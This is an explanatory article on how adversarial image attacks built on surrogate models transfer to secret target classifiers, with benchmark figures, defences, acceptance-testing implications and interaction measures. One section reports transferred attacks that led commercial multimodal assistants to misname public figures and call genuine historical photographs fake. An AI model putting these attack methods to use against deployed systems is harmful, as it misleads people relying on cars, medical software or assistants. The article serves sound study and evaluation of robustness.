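# Transferability of adversarial attacks across vision models and what it means for acceptance testing

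## What is a transferred adversarial attack?

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a computer model misclassifies it, although a person would not. In a transferred attack, the attacker builds the image on one model, the *surrogate model*, and uses it against another, the *target model*. The attacker has full access to the surrogate but may know nothing about the target's inner workings. *Transferability* is the degree to which attacks built on a surrogate also work on a target. It matters for camera systems in cars and software that reads medical scans because their makers usually keep the models secret, and a transferred attack can work without access to them.

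### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class it can report, such as "stop sign" or "yield sign". The class with the highest score is its answer. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the scores through many layers of weighted sums with simple nonlinear steps in between. The weights are set by a training program. For each labelled training image, the program converts the scores to probabilities and computes a number called the *loss*, which is close to zero when the correct class gets nearly all the probability and grows as probability moves to other classes. The program then adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss.

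To know which way to adjust the weights, the program computes a *gradient*, a list of numbers giving how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. An attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the same calculation to find how the loss would change if each pixel in the image became slightly brighter. A positive number means that brightening the pixel makes the correct answer less likely, and a negative number means that darkening it does.

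*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack as a search among all images within a distance ε of the original for the one with the highest loss for the correct label. The distance ε (epsilon) is the *perturbation budget*, the largest change the attacker may make, usually per pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ordinary digital image stores brightness in steps of 1/255, so a budget of 16/255, common in research on transfer, lets each value change by up to 16 steps. The budget is a crude substitute for the real requirement that a person still recognises the picture.

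### One step or many

The cheapest way to run this search comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once, keeps only its sign for each pixel, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, L the loss and ∇ₓL its gradient with respect to the pixels. In a well-known example, a change of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, caused GoogLeNet, a large network, to label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon.

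One gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the original image, and after a full-size step it may no longer point the right way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The symbol Π stands for a correction that moves any pixel the step has pushed outside the budget back inside it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points inside the budget around each of several test images. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, without outliers. From this they conjectured that an attack using only gradients will not find much better solutions than PGD. The conjecture concerns attacks on a model whose gradients the attacker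 has. Extra steps can fit the perturbation so closely to the surrogate that it transfers less well. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a plain ten-step attack did worse than FGSM on most of the unseen models.

### A worked example

A linear classifier, which has no layers, is enough to show how tiny changes add up. In this example, its input is a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 10,000 values between 0 and 1, none of them close to pure black or white. The classifier multiplies each value by a weight and adds the products. It labels the image "stop sign" if the total is above zero and "yield sign" if it is below zero. Every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and a clean picture of a stop sign scores +2.0.

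The attacker can change each pixel by up to 4/255, or about 0.0157. They darken every pixel with a positive weight and brighten every pixel with a negative one. Each pixel lowers the score by only 0.02 × 0.0157, or about 0.0003, but all 10,000 together lower it by 3.14, from +2.0 to −1.14, and the classifier now labels the image a yield sign. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that the score moves by ε·m·n, where ε is the change to each pixel, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. For the same change per pixel, the effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels in the image.

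Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.0157 at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.03, a hundredth of the shift the attacker achieved. A classifier can therefore pass a noise test easily and still fail badly under attack.

A second classifier, trained by another company for the same task on different pictures, has weights of the same magnitude and also gives the clean image a score of +2.0. Its weights agree in sign with those of the first classifier on 90% of the pixels. The attacker's change therefore pushes the second classifier's score down on 9,000 pixels and up on the other 1,000. The net shift is −2.51, which brings the score to −0.51, so the attack succeeds even though the attacker never had access to this model. With 75% agreement, the shift is only −1.57 and the classifier still recognizes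 the stop sign, with a score of +0.43, but doubling the budget to 8/255 makes the attack succeed. With 50% agreement, as expected for unrelated weights, the pushes cancel and the attack fails at any budget.

Real linear classifiers behave much like this. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% after FGSM with a budget of 0.25. They argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same explanation to apply. This is doubtful, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version lie in different linear pieces of the network's function, and that the function bends more often along the attack direction than along a random one. The arithmetic proves that small changes can add up and carry over between similar models, but it doesn't establish why attacks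 on deep networks transfer. There are several competing explanations for that.

### What the attacker knows and wants

In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has the target's weights and gradients and can run PGD on it directly. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, says the main reason to study this case is that it tests a system against the worst adversary it could face. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker has neither weights nor gradients. NIST also recognises intermediate cases, such as an attacker who knows a network's design but not its weights.

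Black-box attacks can be query-based or transfer-based. A *query-based* attacker sends images to the target and uses its outputs to guide the search. These outputs can be scores or just the winning label. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A *transfer-based* attacker does the whole search on a surrogate, without needing any output from the target. The target's operator can limit, charge for or log queries, but can't control what someone does with a surrogate on their own computer. An attacker can also combine the two approaches by using the target's outputs to train a better surrogate.

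An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the target model gives any wrong answer. A *targeted* attack is harder because it must produce one particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit 80". The benchmark by Wang and colleagues allows 300 steps for targeted attacks and 10 for untargeted ones.

The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attacked images that the target misclassifies. The formula in that benchmark includes images the target would have misclassified without the attack. If a model misclassifies 10% of clean images and the reported success rate is 15%, the attack may account for only five percentage points.

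The best-known defence is *adversarial training*, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model their correct labels. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a network for handwritten digits, its error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues formulated the training as two nested steps. An inner search looks for the worst perturbation within the budget, and an outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their best network was 46% accurate against the strongest white-box attacks they tried and 64% accurate against transferred ones. The method takes a good deal of computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean images.

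### The first transferred attacks

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning, and by 2004 researchers had shown how to get spam past linear filters. Modern work on the subject begins with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" and reported that these examples transfer between networks. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in half and trained networks on each half. Then they changed test images just enough that a network trained on the first half misclassified all of them. A network of the same design trained on the second half misclassified 5.9% of these images, compared with 2.4% of images altered with random noise of about the same strength.

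That effect is weak, probably because a minimal change is only just large enough to cross the surrogate's decision boundary. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the same perturbations from an average of 0.062 per pixel to 0.1, the second network's error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same strength. So the direction found on one network also worked on a network that shared none of its training images, provided the change was large enough.

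Goodfellow and colleagues also found that different models tend to make the same mistake. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misread an attacked digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Combining models helped little. A group of twelve networks, answering jointly, misclassified 91.1% of the examples aimed at all twelve and 87.9% of those aimed at only one member.

These experiments took place on the researchers' own machines. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked a remote system. They uploaded MNIST to MetaMind, an online service that trained a network on it and returned only labels. They drew 100 digits by hand on a laptop trackpad, asked the service to label them, and trained a surrogate on the answers. They then moved each image slightly in the direction that changed the surrogate's output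 most, asked for labels again, and retrained. After six rounds, they had trained the surrogate on 6,400 images, but it classified only 67% of real test digits correctly. FGSM examples built on it still fooled the MetaMind network 78.72% of the time. Starting with 150 genuine MNIST digits instead raised this to 84.24%.

In a companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) attacked models hosted by Amazon and Google, using a simple logistic regression as the surrogate and 800 queries to each model. The Amazon model misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples and the Google model 88.94%. The researchers also measured transfer between different types of model. The deep network was the most resistant, with an error rate that ranged from 0.82% to 38.27% depending on the type of model used to build the examples. The rate was highest for examples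 built on a deep network.

The high figures should be discounted somewhat. The MetaMind attack used a budget of 0.3, nearly five times 16/255. Changes that large are acceptable on black-and-white digits but would be obvious in a photograph. The researchers had also created the hosted models in their own accounts. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points this out for Google's service, where customers at the time trained models on their own data. By contrast, it notes, the attackers knew nothing about the training data in a 2017 attack by Liu and colleagues on the image service Clarifai. Success rates against current models vary widely depending on which two models are used.

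### Acceptance testing and secret models

Acceptance testing is used to decide whether a system may be bought, approved or put into service. The standard vocabulary *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2017) defines it as formal testing that lets "a user, customer, or other authorized entity" decide whether to accept a system, so the term covers a regulator as well as a buyer. In the narrower commercial sense, the purchaser usually runs the test after installation, with the supplier taking part, to check whether the product meets the contract.

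In Europe, the decision on cars rests mostly with public authorities. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) requires type-approval, an official finding that a vehicle type or component meets the rules, before a new model goes on sale. According to the German car industry association VDA, technical services working under the national approval authority check the data on a new type, and member states must also spot-check vehicles already on the market. In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency runs the tests or has others run them. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator checks afterwards. For medical devices, the manufacturer normally does the testing and an outside body judges the evidence. In the United States, that body is the Food and Drug Administration. In the European Union, it is a private assessor known as a notified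 body for all but the lowest-risk products. A hospital may then run its own trial before using the software.

In any of these settings, keeping a model secret makes an adversarial attack harder but does not rule it out. An attacker can develop the attack on another model that does a similar job, either downloaded or trained on public images, and the MetaMind experiment suggests that this model need not be a good one. A supplier may argue that attacks are a remote concern because nobody outside the company has the model, but transfer weakens that argument. Secrecy still has some value, as the gap between 46% and 64% accuracy in the work of Mądry and colleagues indicates.

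A buyer or regulator often has no access to the model's weights and so has to test with surrogate models, as an attacker without access would. The choice of surrogate strongly affects the result. In the first experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, the same linear classifier misclassified between 23.4% and 87.1% of the attacked digits, depending on which of five other models was used to build the attack. Larger perturbations explain some of that spread but not all of it, since the attack that reached 23.4% changed the images more than one that reached 38.2%.

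## How often do attacks transfer between image classifiers?

Published success rates for transferred attacks range from under 10% to nearly 100%. The rate depends on the attack, how closely the target resembles the surrogate, and what the researchers count as a success. In their February 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues ran more than a hundred attacks under similar conditions, so their results illustrate the range well.

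### The 2026 benchmark

The study used 1,000 images in the style of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Most of the attacks were built on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, which passes small filters across the image to pick out edges, textures and shapes. The targets included three other convolutional networks and four vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and learn how to combine them. Five defended systems were also tested. One was an adversarially trained model, and the other four either cleaned up the image before classifying it or classified many noisy copies of it.

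The table gives success rates in per cent for six attacks built on ResNet-50. The first column of figures shows white-box success, and the others show transfer. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks, while Swin and ViT are transformers.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Swin | ViT | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 19.4 | 11.9 | 40.0 |
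| I-FGSM (ten steps) | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 39.7 |
| MI-FGSM (ten steps with momentum) | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 28.1 | 14.5 | 40.6 |
| GRA (averaged gradients) | 97.5 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 70.9 | 46.3 | 49.7 |
| DRA (retrained surrogate) | 94.3 | 96.8 | 95.0 | 86.4 | 75.3 | 70.8 |
| OPS (transformed copies) | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 96.3 | 90.6 | 60.9 |

Success on the surrogate is a poor predictor of transfer. I-FGSM, which is PGD started from the original image, fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on 99.6% of images but VGG-16 on only 36.5%, fewer than FGSM did. MI-FGSM adds momentum, a running total of earlier gradients that keeps the search direction steady. It fooled the surrogate on 99.9% of images, VGG-16 on 57.9% and ViT on 14.5%.

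The low rate for MI-FGSM on ViT was mostly due to the weakness of the attack. GRA, which averages the gradients at several points around the current image, reached 46.3% on ViT, and OPS, which combines gradients from many transformed copies of the image, reached 90.6%. A tester who relied on the MI-FGSM result would have badly underestimated the risk.

A target can be easy to fool even if it doesn't resemble the surrogate. The ATT attack, built with ViT as the surrogate, fooled VGG-16 on 79.7% of images but fooled PiT, a transformer like ViT, on only 68.3%. VGG-16 seems easy to fool whichever kind of network the attacker uses as the surrogate.

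### Six ways to improve transfer

Wang and colleagues sort the attacks into six classes:

- Gradient-based attacks, such as MI-FGSM and GRA, change how the attacker computes gradients or combines them from step to step.
- Input-transformation attacks, such as OPS, compute the gradients on altered copies of the image, for example resized, shifted or blended with another picture.
- Attacks with an advanced objective replace the usual classification loss, often with a measure of how far the perturbation has moved the features in the network's middle layers.
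- Generation-based attacks train a second network to produce the adversarial image or the perturbation.
- Model-related attacks, such as DRA, alter the surrogate itself, either by retraining it or by changing how gradients flow back through it.
- Ensemble-based attacks use several surrogates at once.

One theory is that all these kinds of methods work by reducing interactions, the joint effects that parts of the perturbation have on the loss. In every class, at least one attack fooled ViT on more than half of the images without using ViT as the surrogate. Wang and colleagues did not test combinations of attacks from different classes, which may be stronger.

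Ensembles make the attacker less dependent on one surrogate. When Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 together, the success rate on ViT was 32.2%, compared with 14.5% for MI-FGSM using ResNet-50 alone. On Swin, it rose from 28.1% to 65.3%. The models in an ensemble need to differ. Ghost, which creates its ensemble by randomly altering a surrogate, reached only 18.2% on ViT.

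Targeted attacks, which must produce one chosen wrong label, transfer much less reliably than untargeted ones. A plain targeted ensemble attack succeeded almost every time on three of the convolutional networks but on less than 1% of images on each of the four transformers. L2T, a better method that learns which transformations to apply to the image, reached 80.5% on VGG-16 and 41.5% on ViT with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate. A low targeted success rate is therefore weak evidence of safety if the tester tried only one method, and it is not evidence of safety if any wrong answer would be dangerous.

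### Why the figures can mislead

The benchmark's success rates include images that the target model misclassifies without any attack, which can inflate them substantially. FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM perform very differently on VGG-16, but all three score about 40% on the adversarially trained model. This is probably because that model misclassifies nearly 40% of the images even when they are not attacked, since adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images.

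The targeted results support this explanation. An ordinary mistake will rarely match the label the attacker chose, and every targeted attack except OPS succeeded on at most 0.3% of images against this model. Wang and colleagues don't report the model's error rate on clean images, so the explanation remains an inference. If it is right, MI-FGSM raised the error rate by only one or two percentage points. The untargeted versions of OPS and DRA, with success rates of 60.9% and 70.8%, clearly raised it more.

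Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, avoided the problem by counting an attack as successful only when it changed the model's answer. Their MI-FGSM attack succeeded on 1.68% of images against an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They also limited perturbations to 4/255, so the stricter definition explains only part of the difference from 40%.

The usual budget of 16/255 is a reason for caution. A change of that size can be visible, and it is four times the limit that RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, sets for ImageNet. In *SoK*, a review of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) note that almost any attack can succeed nearly 100% of the time on an ordinary model if the budget is large enough. When they halved the budget to 8/255, success in some tests was below 60%.

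Even a small perturbation budget can be enough to fool an undefended model. At 4/255, Djilani and colleagues fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on about 90% of images with LGV, an attack that uses many slightly different versions of its surrogate model. The surrogate was a wider network of the same ResNet design, so this was an easy case for the attacker.

Most experiments also give the attacker knowledge that a real outsider would lack. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues examined the evaluations of 18 earlier attacks in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025). The surrogate and target models shared class labels in every case, and they shared training data in nearly all. Suya and colleagues found no attack designed for an attacker with many images that only partly resemble the target's training data, although they consider this perhaps the most realistic situation.

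To measure how much an attacker gains from knowing the target's training data and classes, Jalwana and colleagues trained surrogate models on about two million images downloaded from services such as Flickr and Google. The surrogates recognised 2, 14 or 25 classes. The researchers used them to train a perturbation generator, then attacked ordinary ImageNet models with it. A single two-class surrogate reduced the targets' accuracy by 20.5% on average, and four 14-class surrogates reduced it by 61.0%. Four surrogates of the same designs, trained on the same ImageNet data and 1,000 classes as the targets, reduced it by 71.9%.

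Jalwana and colleagues conclude that shared data leads researchers to overestimate the threat. But in their experiment, an attacker without the target's data could still achieve most of the same success using public photographs and four modest networks. They tested images from only six classes, though, all of which the surrogates had learned, so the attacker still knew roughly what the target was for.

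Weak comparisons make some new attacks look better than they are. In the benchmark, VMI-FGSM, from 2021, averages 52.7%, while AdaMSI-FGM, from 2024, averages 39.9%. Another published method used four surrogates to guide its queries and needed an average of 1,242 queries per image. Its paper compared it with an older attack that used no surrogates and needed 2,317. Suya and colleagues overturned the claimed advantage by giving the older attack the same four surrogates. They tried transferred examples first and sent queries only for the images on which transfer had failed, which reduced the older attack's average to 117 queries.

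Researchers often stop every attack after the same number of steps, which puts methods with quick steps at a disadvantage. Suya and colleagues instead gave each targeted attack 30 minutes per batch of images. One of the faster methods went from under 20% success at 40 steps to nearly 80%. Success on the surrogate reached 100% almost at once while success on the target was still rising, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. More steps don't always help, however, and in a test against an adversarially trained model, success peaked after about ten steps.

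A buyer who knows only an attack's average result could be seriously wrong about a particular system. The benchmark's average for MI-FGSM is 38.3% with the surrogate included and 33.1% without it. For the plain four-network ensemble, leaving out the surrogates lowers the average from 66.8% to 52.2%. The individual results behind that 52.2% range from 20.6% to 93.8%, and both extremes come from defended systems that clean the image before classifying it.

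Two technical details can also distort a comparison. Some researchers test perturbations with fractional pixel values that an ordinary image file cannot store, so Wang and colleagues recommend saving the images before testing them. They also point out that the current standard weights for ResNet models are more robust than older ones. Results for "ResNet-50" in two papers may therefore come from models with quite different robustness.

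### Strongly defended models

Many transfer attacks that succeed against undefended models rarely fool adversarially trained ones. Djilani and colleagues tested several black-box attacks against nine defended models, using 5,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation budget of 4/255. LGV fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on about 90% of images, but an adversarially trained version on only 2.92%. It fooled Swin-L, a much larger transformer and the most robust model they tested, on 1.03%. The most successful attack on these defended models was Square, which relies entirely on queries. It fooled the defended ResNet-50 on about 16% of images and Swin-L on about 9%.

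These results depend partly on the surrogates, which were all trained in the ordinary way. When Djilani and colleagues switched to an adversarially trained surrogate, Ghost's success rate against Swin-L rose from 0.53% to 8.16%. The rate for BASES, which combines an ensemble with queries, rose from 1.26% to 12.55% when they added defended models to the ensemble. Defended surrogates made attacks on an undefended ResNet-50 less effective, with Ghost's success rate falling from 49.36% to 17.95%. A tester who does not know how the supplier trained the model would therefore need both kinds of surrogate.

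Even the improved attacks succeeded much less often than an attacker with full access could. AutoAttack, a standard white-box test, succeeded on about 26% of images against Swin-L. A low transfer rate on a defended model is evidence of protection against outsiders, but that evidence would not apply to an attacker who obtained the weights.

A model that does well against white-box attacks may not do equally well against transfer attacks. One of the nine models, which combines a defended network with an ordinary one, ranks second on RobustBench, but several transfer attacks fooled it more often than older models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network is the cause, because it resembles the surrogates that attackers usually choose.

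### Classifiers that use hand-made features

Some older or low-power systems compute visual features with a fixed method, such as the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), instead of learning them. HOG records how strongly edges run in each direction within small cells of the image. Its gradients are changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, not the loss gradients that an attacker uses. Such a coarse summary might discard a small perturbation.

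Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, tested this idea on CIFAR-10. They built FGSM and PGD examples on VGG-16 and ran them against four classical classifiers and a small neural network, all using HOG features, with several HOG settings. At a budget of 4/255, FGSM lowered these models' accuracy by 16.6% to 59.1% of its original value, compared with 14.4% for AlexNet, an ordinary convolutional network. FGSM did more damage than PGD every time, which fits the benchmark's finding that plain multi-step attacks can overfit to the surrogate.

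Hsain and colleagues conclude that hand-made features provide no inherent defence. Their experiment is weaker evidence than their figures suggest, because they appear to have measured accuracy on the training images, which a classifier can partly memorise. With the basic HOG settings, for example, a kernel support vector machine, which can draw curved boundaries between classes, was right on 74.3% of the clean images but only 33.4% in cross-validation, where it classified images held back from training. Its score under FGSM was 31.0%, only slightly below the cross-validation score.

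Much of the apparent damage may therefore be a loss of memorised answers. Random noise might have caused the same loss, but Hsain and colleagues did not test it. The same doubt applies to the nearest-neighbour classifier and the decision tree. The linear support vector machine is better evidence, since it scored 42.0% on the clean images, 41.3% in cross-validation and 27.4% under attack. Attacks built on a neural network probably transfer to HOG features, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

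### Production multimodal models

Commercial multimodal models, which accept images and text and reply in words, are a harder test of transfer because the attacker usually doesn't know their design or training data, and because they have no fixed list of classes. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attacked six of these models: OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.2, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus.

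Their surrogates were public versions of CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text as points in a shared space, with each picture close to its description. They altered images so that CLIP placed them near a different picture or phrase. They used only well-known techniques and, in most tests, a perturbation budget of 8/255.

One experiment tested four of the models on 90 altered photographs of ten public figures, asking each model to name the person. (The other two models decline to identify people.) The models failed to give the correct name in 84% to 96% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the wrong name chosen by the attacker in 22% of cases and Grok 4.2 did so in 54%, with the other two tested in between. The rate of attacker-chosen names is more informative than the overall failure rate, which includes any photographs that a model would not have recognised even without the attack.

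In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events to resemble the phrase "fake news". They asked six models, five times per image, whether the photographs were authentic. Claude Opus 4.6 called the event fake in 37.5% of trials and Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview did so in all of them. Eight images are too few to rank the models precisely, but every model gave the false answer at least once for seven of the eight.

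These rates are high for targeted attacks on unknown systems, especially compared with the benchmark's plain ensemble, which almost never made a transformer output the chosen label. Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer to basic visual representations that different models share. The two experiments differ in too many ways to test that explanation, but the results show that an attacker can succeed without a surrogate trained for the target's exact task.

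The attacks worked less well on images with prominent text, probably because the models read the words. For pictures of medicine packages, Zhang and colleagues had to raise the perturbation budget to 32/255, and some models still mentioned the original text in their replies. Even at 4/255 or 8/255, the changes were sometimes noticeable in high-resolution images. The researchers also selected suitable images by hand. A real attacker could do the same, and could test many versions on a private account before using the one that worked best. The researchers therefore regard their success rates as lower bounds.

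## What is a high-order feature interaction, and how is it measured?

Two regions of an image interact if showing both to a classifier changes its output by more, or less, than the sum of the changes each causes alone. This difference can depend on how much of the rest of the image is visible. The *order* of an interaction is the number of other regions visible during the measurement, so a high-order interaction is measured with nearly the whole image visible.

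The measure comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a joint reward among players. Hao Zhang and colleagues introduced the version that separates interactions by order in 2020, while studying a training method called dropout. Other researchers have since used it to explain why classifiers are vulnerable to attack and why some attacks transfer.

### Measuring one pair of regions

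Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, treat the regions of an image as players in a game and the classifier's output as their reward. For any set S of regions, v(S) is the output when only the regions in S are visible and a plain colour covers the rest. The output has to be a single number, so they use the log-odds of the correct class, log(P/(1−P)), where P is the probability the classifier gives to that class.

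Take two regions, i and j, and a *context* S, meaning a set of other regions that stay visible. The joint effect of the pair in that context combines four outputs:

Δv(i,j,S) = v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S∪{i}) − v(S∪{j}) + v(S)

Suppose the output is 1.0 with only the context visible, 1.2 when region i is added, 1.3 when region j is added instead, and 2.0 with both. Separately the regions add 0.2 and 0.3, but together they add 1.0, so Δv is 0.5. A negative value often means the regions carry the same information. For example, if either region alone raises the output from 0 to 1, and the output is still 1 with both, then Δv is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

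In a linear classifier, each region adds a fixed amount to the score whatever else is visible, so Δv is always zero. The linear stop-sign classifier described earlier has no interactions, yet a tiny perturbation fooled both it and a similar classifier. Attacks can therefore succeed and transfer without interactions, although interactions may matter in deep networks.

The interaction of order m, written I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j), is the average of Δv(i,j,S) over all contexts S that contain exactly m regions. In an image with n regions, m runs from 0, where no regions outside the pair are visible, to n − 2, where all the other regions are.

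### Two cases with three regions

With three regions, a pair has just two orders. The table gives the interaction of regions 1 and 2 for two imaginary classifiers, each of which outputs 0 or 1.

| The score is 1 only if | Order 0 (region 3 hidden) | Order 1 (region 3 visible) |
|---|---|---|
| all three regions are visible | 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 |
| regions 1 and 2 are visible | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 |

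The two classifiers have the same interaction at order 1, although one needs three regions and the other needs two. Order measures how much context is visible, not how many regions the classifier needs, so even an edge that crosses two neighbouring patches can produce a strong high-order interaction. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) similarly explain in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* that low and high orders describe the same pairs of regions with less or more of the surrounding image visible.

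The same reasoning works for an image with 256 regions. If the score is 1 when every region of some pattern is visible and 0 otherwise, the interaction between two of those regions equals the chance that a random context contains all the others. For a two-region pattern, the interaction is 1 at every order. For a three-region pattern, it is about 0.50 when 128 other regions are visible and 0.96 when 243 are. For a ten-region pattern, the figures are 0.004 and 0.70. Large patterns appear almost only at high orders, but small patterns appear there too, so strong high-order interactions alone don't show that the classifier relies on large patterns without a check of the lower orders.

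### How interactions add up to the output

Game theorists often divide a reward using the *Shapley value*. If we uncover the regions of an image one at a time in random order, a region's Shapley value is the average change in the model's score when that region appears. If an image has three regions and the score rises from 0 to 1 only when all three are visible, each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the score rises as soon as regions 1 and 2 are both visible, they get 1/2 each and region 3 gets 0.

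For a pair of regions, the *Shapley interaction index* is the Shapley value of one region when the other is always visible, minus its Shapley value when the other is always hidden. It equals the unweighted average of I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j) over all orders. In the table above, that average is 1/2 for the classifier that needs three regions and 1 for the classifier that needs two.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, prove that the interactions also add up to the output for the whole image:

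v(N) = v(∅) + Σᵢ [v({i}) − v(∅)] + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₘ (n−1−m)/(n(n−1)) · I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j)

N is the set of all regions and ∅ is the empty set, so v(∅) is the output for a fully covered image. The next term adds the effect of each region on its own. The last term adds the weighted interactions and counts every pair twice, as (i,j) and as (j,i).

The weights follow from the random uncovering. A region is equally likely to appear with any number of regions already visible, from 0 to n − 1. An interaction of order m contributes only if more than m regions are already visible, which happens in n − 1 − m of the n cases. Dividing by n − 1 averages over the region's possible partners. For the classifier that needs all three regions, each of the six ordered pairs has an interaction of 1 at order 1. Each interaction has a weight of 1/6, so together they give the full score of 1.

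The weights shrink as the order rises, so a graph of unweighted interactions can make high orders look more important to the output than they are. With 256 regions, an interaction of order 243 has about a twentieth of the weight of one of order 0.

### Estimating interactions in practice

A standard ImageNet input has 224 by 224 pixels, too many to treat each as a player, so researchers usually divide it into a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches. That still leaves 32,640 pairs of patches and, at the middle orders, about 10⁷⁵ contexts for each pair, so they have to sample.

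In 2021, Deng and colleagues used 50 correctly classified images, 200 pairs of patches per image, 13 orders, and 100 random contexts for each pair and order. Each context needs four outputs, so measuring one classifier this way takes more than 40 million masked images. The method needs no gradients, so a tester could in principle apply it to a model whose internals are secret, as long as it returns probabilities, but few suppliers would allow that many queries.

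To check the sampling, Deng and colleagues repeated the measurement on two networks. The results differed between runs by less than 5% on average with 100 contexts per pair, and by less than 10% with 200 pairs. This check did not cover the choice of images. Fifty images, each from a different class, cover only a twentieth of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and one image is weak evidence about its class.

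Deng and colleagues also sampled only pairs at most two patches apart, because interactions are usually stronger between neighbours. *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2022) used the same settings. The high-order interactions in both studies are therefore between nearby patches with most of the image visible, although the name might suggest links between distant parts of the picture.

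Most studies report *interaction strength*, which is the absolute value of each interaction, averaged over pairs and images and divided by the average across all orders. This allows comparisons between networks but hides whether the regions strengthen or weaken each other's effect. Sumiyasu and colleagues found that four networks had similar strength curves but differed when the signs were kept. At order 0, the middle half of the values for Swin-T, a small transformer, were all positive, while those for ResNet-18, a convolutional network, included both positive and negative values.

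### The effect of masking

Removing a region from an image leaves a space that something has to fill. The usual choice is the average colour of the dataset, which affects the measurement in two ways.

Covering a region that already has the average colour doesn't change the image, so Δv is zero at every order and the region shows no interaction, even if the classifier relies on it being plain.

Heavily masked images also look unlike anything the classifier saw in training. At order 0, the classifier receives at most two small patches on a flat background and may react to the artificial edges around them. At the highest order, at most two patches are missing and the image looks almost normal. Comparing low and high orders therefore partly means comparing unusual images with nearly normal ones.

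Ren and colleagues tested whether the fill matters by repeating one analysis on ResNet-18 with masked values set to zero instead of the average. They reached the same conclusion about attacked images. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test compared only two uniform fills on a single network. Blurring the hidden regions or filling them with plausible scenery might give different results.

### Weak interactions at middle orders

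In 2021, Deng and colleagues reported that image classifiers have strong interactions when less than about 10% or more than about 90% of the image is visible, and weak ones when about half is. They called this a *representation bottleneck*. In 2025, Deng and colleagues found the same U-shaped curve in vision transformers and in networks for text, tables and three-dimensional shapes. The curve was already there after ten passes through the training data. Sumiyasu and colleagues, a separate research group, also found strong interactions at both ends of the curve in two convolutional networks and two transformers, but they used the same sampling settings, so their result would share any flaw in the method.

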